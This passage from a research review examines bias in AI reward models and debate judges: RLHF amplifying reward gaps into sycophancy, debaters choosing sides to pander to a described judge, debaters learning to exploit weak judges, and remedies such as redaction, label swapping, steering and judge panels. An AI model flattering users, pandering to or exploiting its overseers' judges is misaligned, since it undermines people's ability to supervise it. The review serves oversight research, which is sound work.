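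The calculation also assumes that training reaches the best solution and that the marker changes every score by the same amount. Marked and unmarked answers must otherwise earn the same range of scores. The original model must already use the marker sometimes, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

A slight preference among the people or AI judges who compare answers is enough to create a gap of this size. In the usual method for training reward models, the gap between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks one over the other. If a judge picks the marked answer 55% of the time when the two are otherwise equal, the odds are 55 to 45 and the gap is 0.2. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training could then raise the marker's use from 20% to 65%.

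The average gap can mislead when scores vary more widely. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that any yes-or-no feature of a text becomes more common exactly when texts with the feature have a higher average of exp(reward / penalty weight) than texts without it. This average depends heavily on the best-scoring texts. Suppose every unmarked answer scores 0.2, while nine in ten marked answers score 0.1 and the tenth scores 0.6. The marked answers average only 0.15, but with a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of a marked answer still rise almost sixfold.

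Under this formula, only reward differences between answers to the same prompt affect training. If a reward model takes 0.4 points off every answer to a question written in AAE, the relative odds of those answers stay the same. The gaps in *The Dialect Tax* may largely be of this kind, because only the question's dialect changed. Training can, however, amplify the preference for answering AAE prompts in standard English. It can also amplify the loss of accuracy on AAE, because when a reward model ranks a worse answer higher, the trained model learns to give that answer.

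None of these dialect studies trained a language model against the reward models and checked how its writing changed. The best evidence that a gap in reward scores predicts such a change comes from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions whose prompts contained a false belief and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

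They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased the share of winning answers that agreed with the user on questions where agreement had scored higher, and reduced it on the others. This method doesn't retrain the model, but it favors high-reward answers much as training with the reward model does.

Tulu 3's bias towards claims it accepted grew most during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. Under some conditions, DPO has the same best solution as training with a reward model, so it could amplify a lopsided set of comparisons in the same way.

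Raising the penalty weight would limit the growth, but it can also hold back useful learning. In the tests of different weights, a small model trained with a weight of 0.3 could solve only 21% of problems on one task within eight tries, compared with 82% for a method that replayed earlier solutions instead. The high weight did not cause this harm on another task.

Repeating the training can undo the penalty's protection. Some developers periodically replace the original model in the penalty with the latest trained version and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, *k* rounds of this are equivalent to dividing the penalty weight by *k*. In the example with a weight of 0.1, a second round would raise the favoured marker from 65% to 93%, and a third would raise it to 99%.

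Correcting the reward is more precise. In the simple example, taking 0.2 points off every answer with the favoured marker would keep the marker's use at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of correction stops the marker's use from growing with the smallest possible change to the trained model, but they have not tested it in training. The correction also needs a detector that reliably recognises the marker, which is much easier for a fixed phrase like "I am a woman" than for a dialect.

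## Debate judges and the supervision of stronger systems

Developers can check a reward model's scores against their own reading of the answers. Debate is meant for questions whose answers they can't judge well themselves, so a bias in the judge is harder to notice. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) write in *Confirmation bias* that it depends on truthful arguments having a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019) offer a mathematical framework for studying when debate gives them this advantage in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*

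The advantage also has to come from something connected with the truth. Suppose that in a set of test debates, the false side always writes in slang and the true side in formal prose. A judge that dislikes slang would pick the right winner nearly every time without following the arguments. It would then fail when a true claim was written in slang, and the developers could not have foreseen this from its test results.

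*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports experiments on code and logic problems in which a critic attacked a proposed answer. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the criticism as a reason to check the answer rather than as the word of an authority. The benefit came mostly from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. A judge that takes the critic's word relies more on its opinion of the critic than a judge that checks the answer, so signs of the critic's identity can affect its decision more.

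A brief search found no experiment that varies dialect or group markers inside a debate before an AI judge. The claim that the biases researchers have found in graders and reward models would weaken debate is therefore an inference. The closest experiments assign a belief to the judge but don't assign the arguer to a group.

### People who already have a view

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In 896 sessions, the participants judged a specific claim, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer before and after either a debate or a consultation with a single AI adviser. The table shows how often they were right:

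| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate added about seven points for both groups, but they responded differently to a lone adviser (consultancy). When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right one kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Debate therefore clearly beat consultancy among mainstream judges, while its 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

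These results are encouraging for debate, but the judges' beliefs handicapped them only mildly. Before hearing any argument, sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges, so their general views had little effect on their answers to the specific claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges whose loyalties strongly favour the wrong side.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) increased the handicap in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to accept the false claim that American policy on them in the 1970s covered only exploratory research. Two copies of Claude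 Opus 4.5 argued the true and false claims in three short turns each.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, so part of its rise may be a return towards the average. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be chance.

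Human judges who were highly confident after the debate were right more often than judges overall. Among all the judges who had read a debate on the claim in question, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, 61.3% chose the true claim. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% did.

### Knowing which answer the system prefers

In both experiments the researchers assigned the debaters their sides, so judges could not learn which answer the AI system would have given on its own. Recchia and colleagues studied a more ordinary situation in which people see the system's own answer and know it is usually right.

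In the first experiment, 192 participants answered questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. Half read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely, and the other half went straight to the conversation. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong.

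Overall accuracy is a poor measure of supervision here. GPT-4 gave three right answers for every wrong one, so someone who accepted every answer would be right 75% of the time but catch no mistakes. For the same reason, a two-point drop in accuracy on its right answers would cancel out a six-point gain on its wrong ones.

Knowing that an answer comes from the system works like an author label. It is evidence that the answer is right, because the system usually is, and a person who only wanted the best answer would use it. But a supervisor has to find the cases where the system is wrong, and in those cases the label is always misleading.

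Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On its factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, and it involves no skill at judging arguments.

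### AI judges with an assigned belief

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the COVID-19 debates while playing the people from their study. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when the debaters did not. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. The researchers conclude that persona judges could be useful supervisors.

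However, the personas do not seem to have reproduced human loyalties. In debates, they made GPT-4o more accurate, but it agreed with the human judges' verdicts 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. In consultancy, the persona raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. GPT-4o also played the debaters, so the experiment did not test a weak judge supervising a stronger system.

Carro and colleagues used judges that mostly scored below the debaters on standard benchmarks, and their results are less encouraging. They tested each judge without an assigned belief, then told it to hold either the true or the false general belief about the subject. Three of their judges changed as follows after reading the debates:

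| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

Among judges with no assigned belief, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2. When given a false belief, GPT-5.2 became less accurate after the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost the reverse pattern. So a test of a neutral judge doesn't predict how the same model will behave once it has an assigned belief. The smallest models fared worst. With no assigned belief, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is close to chance.

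For Claude Sonnet 4, debate pushed judges further towards the belief they already held. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell among those with the false one. A lone adviser had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% among those with the false one. This may be because a debate always includes a well-made case for the side the judge already favours, whereas half of all advisers argue only for the other side.

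Some of this may reflect the judge's instructions, which were to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief might have been following the first instruction. Another limitation is that most of the judges without an assigned belief already knew the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate.

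That may explain why earlier work found larger benefits for AI judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters argued about what happened in a science-fiction story that they had read but the judge could not see. The judge had no prior knowledge to rely on, so the arguments could help a great deal. Even in that setting, human judges outperformed AI judges in every format.

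### Debaters who know their judge

A bias in the judge does more damage if debaters can find and exploit it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, by several of the same researchers as the 2026 study, tested whether models would try to do this. The experimenters measured four models' opinions on 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They then described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it, and asked which side it wanted to argue. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might learn that its judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes.

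The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge described to them over the side they had endorsed earlier. They did this whether they faced an opponent or were the only adviser.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged these debates with no persona and an instruction to stay objective. The experiment therefore shows how debaters use information about a judge, but not whether pandering works on a judge who fits the description. Pandering may have backfired with this neutral judge, because the models won more often when they argued for what they believed. The questions had no right answers, so the study could not measure whether pandering made verdicts less accurate.

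In most debate proposals, the developer assigns the sides, so a debater can't change its conclusion to please the judge, but it can still change its vocabulary, its examples and the people it quotes.

### Ranking speeches as people do

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) addresses a separate question, whether AI judges are good at assessing debate at all. It compared 23 models with people on 631 opening speeches, averaging about 600 words. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5. Larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with one another.

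But the strong models were harsher mainly towards speeches written by older software. Qwen 2.5 72B gave human debaters an average score of about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. All five judges tested on speeches by the newer GPT-4.1 rated them above those of expert human debaters, although no people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches for comparison.

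None of this shows that the judges would pick the true side of a debate. The speeches all supported their topic, the topics were matters of opinion, and the benchmark uses human ratings as the standard. If the human raters and the model shared a prejudice against some way of speaking, it would count as agreement. The speeches also did not present the same argument from speakers of different groups.

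### What a marker could cost

A judge's reaction to a marker could affect the accuracy of debate. Suppose, for example, that an AI judge picks the true side 75% of the time. The odds are then 3 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is about 1.10. Suppose also that a marker, such as a dialect, lowers the log-odds of the side that carries it by 0.35.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical style moved the verdicts of 369 people towards the side using it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, or about 0.35 in log-odds when a contest is otherwise even. Nobody has measured how much a group marker moves an AI judge's verdicts, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

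If the true side carries the marker, its log-odds fall to about 0.75, and the judge is right 68% of the time. If the false side carries it, the log-odds rise to 1.45 and the judge is right 81% of the time. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a majority vote among three judges who share the bias but otherwise make their mistakes independently:

| Who carries the discounted marker | One judge | Majority of three |
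|---|---|---|
| Neither side, or both | 75% | 84% |
| One side, at random | 74% | 83% |
| Always the false side | 81% | 91% |
| Always the true side | 68% | 76% |

When markers fall at random, the bias lowers accuracy by less than one point, because it corrects almost as many verdicts as it spoils. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably miss it. When the marker always falls on the false side, as in the test debates where only that side used slang, the bias makes the judge look better than it is. The loss of accuracy becomes visible when the marker falls on the true side.

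A panel helps in this example but doesn't remove the bias. Three biased judges do about as well as one unbiased judge, and it would take seven to match the 84% accuracy of three unbiased judges. The accuracy of a three-judge panel is *p*²(3 − 2*p*), where *p* is the accuracy of each judge. This is higher than *p* when *p* is above one half and lower when *p* is below one half.

This matters for the difficult questions that debate is meant to settle. Suppose that, without the marker, each judge would be right only 55% of the time and a majority of three would be right 57% of the time. With the marker on the true side, each judge's accuracy falls to 46% and the majority's to 44%, so the panel becomes slightly less accurate than a single judge.

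Real panels of AI judges also share more than one bias. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, expanding a panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain. When most members of a panel had the same false belief, a vote kept the error. Discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not help. Judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

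The model describes single verdicts, but developers may also use verdicts to train debaters. If two cases were equally good, the one without the discounted marker would win about 59% of the time, and training can enlarge a small preference like this. Carro and colleagues cite two training experiments from 2026 with differing results. In Wells and others' experiment, training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In Kenton and others' experiment, debate training led to less gaming of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback.

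### When both sides adopt the favoured style

Debate between AI systems can avoid this problem because neither debater is stuck with an accent or a dialect. If the judge prefers formal English, both can write it. The preference then helps both sides equally, and the judge is back at 75%. Training should push debaters towards the favoured style, since one that kept using a discounted style would keep losing. Consultancy has no such protection, because a lone adviser gains from the favoured style whether or not the adviser is right.

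Rahman and colleagues' results with persona judges offer some support. Accuracy was no lower when both debaters knew the judge's politics, religion and beliefs than when neither did. If the true and false sides both appealed to the judge's background, their appeals may have cancelled out.

The debaters may also have made little effort to appeal to the judge's persona. The researchers had two models classify the persuasive techniques in the arguments given to human judges, and those arguments relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on building rapport. The researchers do not report the same analysis for arguments written with a judge's persona in mind, or say whether those debaters borrowed the vocabulary of the judge's group. Both debaters were also the same model, so neither was better at detecting what the judge liked.

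The effect of a style cancels out only if both sides can adopt it with the same penalty, and they can't when a marker is tied to one position. In the invented example about driving licences, the judge deducted 0.8 points for the word "illegal" and 0.4 points when an argument's vocabulary did not match its position. A debater supporting licences would write "undocumented" and lose nothing. A debater opposing them would also choose "undocumented", because the mismatch would lose it 0.4 points while "illegal" would lose it 0.8. Both debaters would then use the same term, but the one opposing licences would still start 0.4 points behind.

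A neutral phrase such as "immigrants without legal status" might solve the problem in that debate, if the judge associated it with neither side. In other debates, the judge may have learned that one group holds a certain view, so the conclusion itself identifies the group, however it is worded. If such an argument gets a low score, it is hard to tell whether the score reflects the group affiliation or the judge's disagreement with the conclusion.

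A label that only one side can carry causes the same difficulty. If the judge knows which answer the supervised system prefers, the opponent can copy the system's style but can't defend the same answer.

### Evidence in other people's words

Quotations are harder still to restyle. In a hypothetical debate over whether drivers regularly speed on Mill Street, the correct answer is yes, and the best evidence is what residents say. One resident, who speaks African American English (AAE), told a reporter that "drivers be speeding" there. The other side quotes a city report, written in standard English, that recorded no speeding on the day of its survey. Both debaters write formal prose, but only the correct side's evidence is in AAE.

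The debater on the true side has three options, each with a drawback. It can keep the quotation, but the judge will discount it and may misread the habitual "be". It can paraphrase the resident, but then the judge has only the debater's word for what the resident said. Or it can leave the resident out and argue from weaker evidence. If debaters learn to take the last option, the transcripts will no longer show the judge's bias, because the judge will never see the testimony it would have discounted.

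Quotations are especially important when the judge cannot read the source. *Arguing for the truth* describes experiments by Michael and others in which judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the excerpts the debaters chose to reveal. Those excerpts were the judges' only direct view of the evidence, so a judge that discounts an excerpt because it sounds like an outgroup is discounting the part of the debate meant to keep the debaters honest.

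The problem would be most serious where the facts depend on what members of one group saw or experienced, as with complaints about policing, housing or treatment at work. Zhou and colleagues, who tested how well models reason about questions in AAE, note that its speakers already face discrimination in education, housing, employment and criminal justice. A bias against their testimony would systematically disadvantage the side that relied on it. If that side was right in eight cases out of ten, the illustrative judge would be right about 71% of the time, and if that side was always right, the judge would be right about 68% of the time.

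Researchers could test this directly using debates with known answers in which one side quotes a witness. They would prepare each quotation in AAE and in standard English, and native speakers would confirm that the two versions mean the same thing. The witness would support the true side in half the debates and the false side in the other half. Asking the judge to restate the quotation before giving its verdict would identify misreadings. Running the experiment again with both sides quoting AAE speakers would show whether the marker's effect cancels out when both sides share it.

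To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 68%, such a test would need around 630 debates in each condition if the conditions used different debates. Using the same debates and changing only the quotation would reduce that number and show which verdicts the dialect had reversed.

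## Which remedies work

Deleting an author label such as "written by a person from China" removes that cue completely but leaves any slang in the argument itself, so the remedy has to match the cue. Few studies have tested a remedy on judges scoring the same argument with different group markers, so much of the evidence for these remedies comes from related tasks, such as hiring decisions and comparisons of chatbot answers.

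### Hiding the label

A language model can easily remove names, parties and employers from a text. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) anonymised texts before an AI judge compared them, and 87 of 90 came out fully anonymised. That count covers only explicit identifiers, so a text counted as anonymised could still reveal its author through dialect.

The main drawback of hiding source details is that it removes legitimate information, such as the fact that a road safety engineer supplied the injury figures for Mill Street. Hiding only some details reduces this loss. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency medicine, removed patients' names and genders but kept their ages, which can matter medically. A developer could likewise keep the engineer's job title and delete the name and nationality. Alternatively, one judge could rate the reasoning without any label, and a second judge,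 given the credentials, could rate how believable the facts are.

### Telling the judge to ignore the label

An instruction to disregard identity costs almost nothing, but it is a poor substitute for hiding. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each appeared with eight combinations of race and gender, and once with neither. The table shows how far the log-odds of "yes" were, on average, from the same model's answer when it had no information about race or gender:

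| What the model was told | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only this redacted version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. In the last row, the model was given a clean version of the case, but the original was still in the conversation.

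The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, and the redacted version made those differences statistically insignificant. Part of the extra distance came from a general shift towards "yes" or "no", which matters less when a judge only has to rank people. But individual decisions could still be badly wrong. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67, then favoured women by 1.95 when it tried to answer as if gender were unknown.

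Consulting a separate copy of the model that saw only the redacted text worked much better. Models usually adopted their blind copy's answer when shown it, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. The method also helped with disputes in which one party was "me". Telling GPT-4.1 not to favour the user made it favour the other side. Replacing "me" and "them" with random letters let a blind copy judge the dispute, and GPT-4.1 accepted that verdict 83% of the time when it suited the user and 76% when it didn't. A developer would therefore do better to use the blind copy's verdict directly, which takes a single call to the model plus the work of redaction.

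Instructions have also failed with other cues. Jadhav and colleagues told their graders to ignore informal style, but it still affected the grades. Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, and none removed the preference for accepted claims.

### Swapping labels and averaging

Sometimes the judge has to see a label, or may guess at an author if none is given. The developer can then run each comparison twice with the labels exchanged. Suppose two arguments deserve 70 and 66, and the judge adds 6 points to whichever one carries the label "professor":

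| | Argument A | Argument B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Professor" on A | 76 | 66 | 10 |
| "Professor" on B | 70 | 72 | −2 |
| Average | 73 | 69 | 4 |

Each argument carries the label once, so both gain 3 points on average and the gap between them is the true 4 points. This method doubles the number of judgments and, like hiding the label, removes any part of the 6 points that reflected real expertise.

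The method works only if the label adds the same amount to both arguments. If "professor" added 6 points to A but only 2 to B, the averages would be 73 and 67, a gap of 6 instead of the true 4. The error is half the difference between the label's two effects. This is a concern with party names. In Loi's experiment, the civil-rights argument led the national-security one by 0.38 when both carried CODEPINK's name and by 0.08 when both carried the College Republicans'. Averaging gives a lead of 0.23, but without an unlabelled score, we can't check whether that is right.

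Averaging pairwise verdicts produces ties. In the earlier example with "resident" and "newcomer", 25 of the 100 pairs would have no winner, and the developer would need another way to settle them.

Averaging a model's internal representations is less predictable. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) replaced a model's internal representation of an applicant's race with an average across races. For LLaMA 3.2, this reduced a measure of bias in admissions from 14.2 to 9.58, but the bias changed direction and favoured White applicants over Asian ones. No method the researchers tried worked for that model's hiring decisions. Kumar and colleagues use random prefixes to apply the same balancing idea to reward models' training data.

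None of this works directly when the wording itself is the cue, because swapping dialects means rewriting both texts, and the new versions may differ slightly in meaning from the originals.

### Rewriting arguments in one register

The alternative is to rewrite every argument in the same register, usually standard English, and have the judge compare the rewritten versions. This can remove dialect, slang and some partisan terms, but it can't hide a group identity that the judge infers from the conclusion. It is unsuitable when the judge also has to mark the quality of the writing.

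The rewriter may change the argument, for example by misreading the habitual "be". It may also drop a hedge, turning "may reduce injuries" into "reduces injuries", which is a different claim. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer review, rewrote texts in a non-native style under instructions that allowed less varied vocabulary and grammar but forbade any change to the strength or scope of the scientific claims.

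Checks on a rewriter should score style and meaning separately, because errors in meaning would be hard to notice in fluent text. In *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025), three native Greek speakers gave rewritten dialect proverbs separate ratings for fluency in standard Greek and preserved meaning. The best system combined GPT-4o with handwritten grammar rules, and the raters preferred its version about 90% of the time.

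Rewriting may also leave enough of the original style for a judge to recognise. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to stop judges from favouring their own answers. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the preference, but it returned when they neutralised the differences in style more completely. They suggest that models can recognise their own work at several levels of meaning. If judges can recognise a group's writing in the same way, an author's examples and concerns could still reveal the group after the slang is removed.

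### Changing the model's internal state

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that translation into standard English erases the dialect instead of removing the bias against it. The study tests activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs, without changing the text or the model's weights.

The researchers had a model translate 17,479 real AAE tweets into standard English. They ran 7,000 pairs through each of six open models and recorded the internal state at every layer. The average difference between the states for the two versions gave a direction pointing from standard English towards AAE. To find the layers that mattered most, they scrambled the AAE features in the input and restored one layer at a time. They then added the direction at the four most influential layers whenever the model ran.

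One test gave the model the start of an AAE tweet and asked it to choose between an AAE and a standard English ending. The table shows how often four of the models chose the AAE ending:

| Model | No remedy | Examples in the prompt | Light extra training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
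| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering had the largest effect of the methods tested on all six models. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures, which depend heavily on the test items. Before steering, Gemma chose the AAE ending 42.9% of the time in this test but 63.4% in the main audit, a difference larger than the gain from steering.

A sentiment test is more relevant to judging. The models labelled both versions of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, and steering reduced the share of pairs with different labels from 26% to 14% for Phi-4 and from 49% to 35% for Llama. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by 2.5 points at most. But too much steering caused harm. At the highest strength, Phi-4 chose the standard English ending for a standard English tweet 68% of the time, down from 89%.

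Steering requires access to the model's internals, so users of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 or Claude can't apply it themselves. The study also didn't test how models score arguments. Steering that makes a model more likely to continue a text in AAE won't necessarily make it score AAE arguments more fairly, although the sentiment results give some reason to try it.

### Asking for reasoning

Reasoning before a verdict seems to make AI judges more consistent in general. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding a sentence about one author's identity, such as their race, gender or health, to comparisons judged by Qwen3 4B. The verdict stayed the same 87.8% of the time without reasoning and 93.2% with it. An irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter gave similar figures, 89.2% and 93.8%, so most of the improvement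 had little to do with identity.

Other results are mixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning weakened social stereotypes in some model families but left other word associations intact. One explanation it offers is that reasoning brings out values that training emphasised. If so, reasoning may help more with race and gender than with slang or education. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that bias can build up during reasoning, although turning off reasoning made the models perform worse.

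Reasoning takes more computation, a little under twice as much for Jayarao and colleagues' judge. It is also an unreliable check for bias, because judges' explanations often don't mention the label that changed the verdict.

Having judges use a fixed set of criteria may be a better use of effort. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges write criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. This reduced the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers by 16.1%. The researchers did not test group cues.

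### Panels of different models

A panel can cancel biases that differ from judge to judge, but not biases that the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models share. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

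> *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation)

which gives about 2.2 for these nine. At that correlation, even an enormous panel would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second dataset it scored 77.7%, well below the best judge's 84.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because the best judge was a different model on each dataset and nobody knows in advance which it will be. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the first dataset, so using the panel was better than picking one judge at random.

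Other 2026 studies reached similar conclusions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the median of several judges' marks was not significantly better than the best judge's marks on any of seven datasets. Panels modestly improved consistency in Feng and colleagues' tests. On easy comparisons, a panel of three weaker models gave order-dependent verdicts 11.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the best of the three alone.

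None of these studies varied the author's group, but results from Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that picking a judge at random for each verdict would not remove a bias the judges share. GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama and Claude all preferred stories by "educated" authors, so choosing randomly among the four would still leave a shift of about 35 points. A shared bias likewise persists when three judges vote on a debate.

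### Discussion among judges

Letting judges talk to one another can make verdicts less robust. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired a judge with a critic that challenged its verdicts, then measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change, such as reversing the order of the answers or adding a claim that most people preferred one of them.

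A version of Qwen 32B working alone kept its verdict 77.2% of the time when the order changed. After one round with a critic, that rate fell to 69.6% when the critic was a copy of itself and 59.4% when the critic was DeepSeek-V3. For the claim about popular opinion, the rate fell from 72.8% to 68.7% with the copy and 64.2% with DeepSeek-V3. Further rounds recovered little of the loss. Some of the fall may be noise, because a longer exchange offers more chances for a verdict to change, and the researchers had encouraged the critic to disagree.

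In Feng and colleagues' tests, discussion raised the share of order-dependent verdicts on easy comparisons from 12.9% to 33.4% for a small Qwen model and from 18.0% to 26.1% for a larger one. The one exception was the larger model on hard comparisons, where the share fell from 64.9% to 51.8%.

A safer design keeps the judges apart until each has given a verdict. Ma and colleagues also tested a "meta-judge", a model that reads several independent judgments. Bias was about the same as for a single judge when the meta-judge picked the best judgment, but lower when it wrote its own verdict after reading them all. Neither study used group labels, but the claim about popular opinion is a social cue, and discussion did not protect judges against it.

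### Paired testing in practice

Developers already use paired tests for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an evaluation with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives, such as for essays supporting Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also records refusals and whether the replies acknowledge opposing views.

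Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models ran with different settings and system prompts, so small differences in score mean little.

The grader is itself an AI judge, made by the company whose models it was grading, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with other graders. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness for 92% of pairs and with Opus for 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time, and graders with the same political bias would agree even when both were wrong.

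According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest gap between the graders was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply merely said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer. Claude marked such pairs as failures. The two graders had the same instructions but applied different standards of equal treatment, which a single score doesn't show.

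This evaluation tests how models write for each side, not how they judge arguments. The replies in a pair also differ in content, so they aren't strictly matched. A developer could test the grader by showing it the same reply under each party's name and seeing whether the grade changes.

### A minimum audit for an AI judge

An audit should start with matched pairs for several groups, including politically opposed ones, and use more than one kind of cue for each group. A native speaker needs to review the dialect pairs. Tonneau and colleagues assembled 14,440 dialect prompts from 546 translated parts, so that one reviewer could check every part for changed meaning, unnatural wording and added stereotypes.

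The audit also needs two baselines, one that repeats the judgment with nothing changed and one that adds an irrelevant sentence, as Jayarao and colleagues did. Without the second, an auditor could mistake the effect of adding any sentence for an effect of identity. The repeats should use the same model on the same service as the main test. *EQUITRIAGE* measured noise for one model on a different service from its main run, so that baseline is only approximate.

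Studies should report the direction of the effect, not just how many judgments changed. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that cues in the prompt improved code judges' accuracy when they favoured the right answer and reduced it when they favoured the wrong one. Averaging the two cases could make an easily swayed judge look accurate. The researchers recommend reporting sensitivity to cues alongside accuracy.

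Finally, the audit should break results down by topic. These invented figures show why:

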